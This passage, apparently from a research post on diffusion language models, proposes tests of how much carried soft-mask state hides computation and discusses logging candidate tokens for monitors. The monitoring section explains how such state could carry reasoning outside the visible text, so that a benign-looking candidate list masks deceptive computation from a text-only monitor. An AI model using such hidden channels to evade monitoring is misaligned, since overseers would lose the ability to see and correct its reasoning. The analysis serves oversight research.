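4. Keep only the part of the state that a printed candidate list describes, replace the rest with its average over many runs, and repeat the comparison.

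A large $I$ could have two causes. The state may contain the result of longer computation on the current text, or it may preserve information from earlier steps that the text no longer shows. Rebuilding the state with five or ten extra runs instead of one would help distinguish them. If the gap closes, the state mostly saves computation that can be repeated from the current text; otherwise, the information from earlier steps matters.

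Published ablations cover parts of this test. In the closest one, Jo and colleagues rebuilt the vector from the current text every $k$ steps, and text quality improved as $k$ grew. Rebuilding more often therefore lowers quality but improves legibility. Rebuilding every ten steps, for example, would limit the opaque depth of the twelve-block model to 132 blocks instead of 12,288. Their sampled-token control passed on one readable word per position, but nobody tried passing on a weighted list of candidates instead.

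*Latent Refinement Decoding* comes close to the test for soft masks by comparing soft and plain masks in otherwise identical texts, but only at positions where the model was about to make a mistake. Restricting DiffusionGemma's state to a few tokens applies the fourth part of the test to a different kind of model. All of these experiments measured the quality of the output, not whether a reader could predict or explain what the model did next.

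### Whether logging can make up for the loss

One view is that any carried state weakens monitoring, because it lets computation build up outside the text, where a monitor that reads only the text may miss it. Printing the candidates might then create false confidence, because a list can look harmless while the exact weights, or the rest of the vector, carry something else. Engels and colleagues concede that calling a translated vector interpretable carries a higher risk of mistaking deceptive reasoning for benign than reading ordinary text does.

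Logged predictions could, however, show more than the finished text does. In the question about square numbers, DiffusionGemma had to give its answer before its reasoning. Its leading answer was first 9, which would be right if 400 itself counts, then changed to 8 as the reasoning filled in. Only the log shows the rejected answer and the order of events. Engels and colleagues suggest that giving such candidates to a monitor might make diffusion models easier to monitor than autoregressive ones, but they haven't tested this.

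This advantage doesn't require a carried state, since a standard masked model also computes a full distribution at every mask and anyone running it can save the numbers. In standard decoding, a candidate that the sampler doesn't draw has no further effect, so the log records only what the network predicted, and keeping it is optional. With soft masks, the next step receives the listed candidates as input, so a monitor that ignores them misses part of what the model works from. Logging them is necessary to keep the same level of oversight as in standard decoding.

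Recording three candidates at every retained mask also produces a lot of data, about 1.6 million entries for a 1,024-token text generated in 1,024 steps. A monitor would need a filtered version, for instance one without repeated candidates or those similar to the final words. Such a filter would keep the 3 that became "Gold", but it could also discard small shifts in the weights, and nobody yet knows whether those matter.
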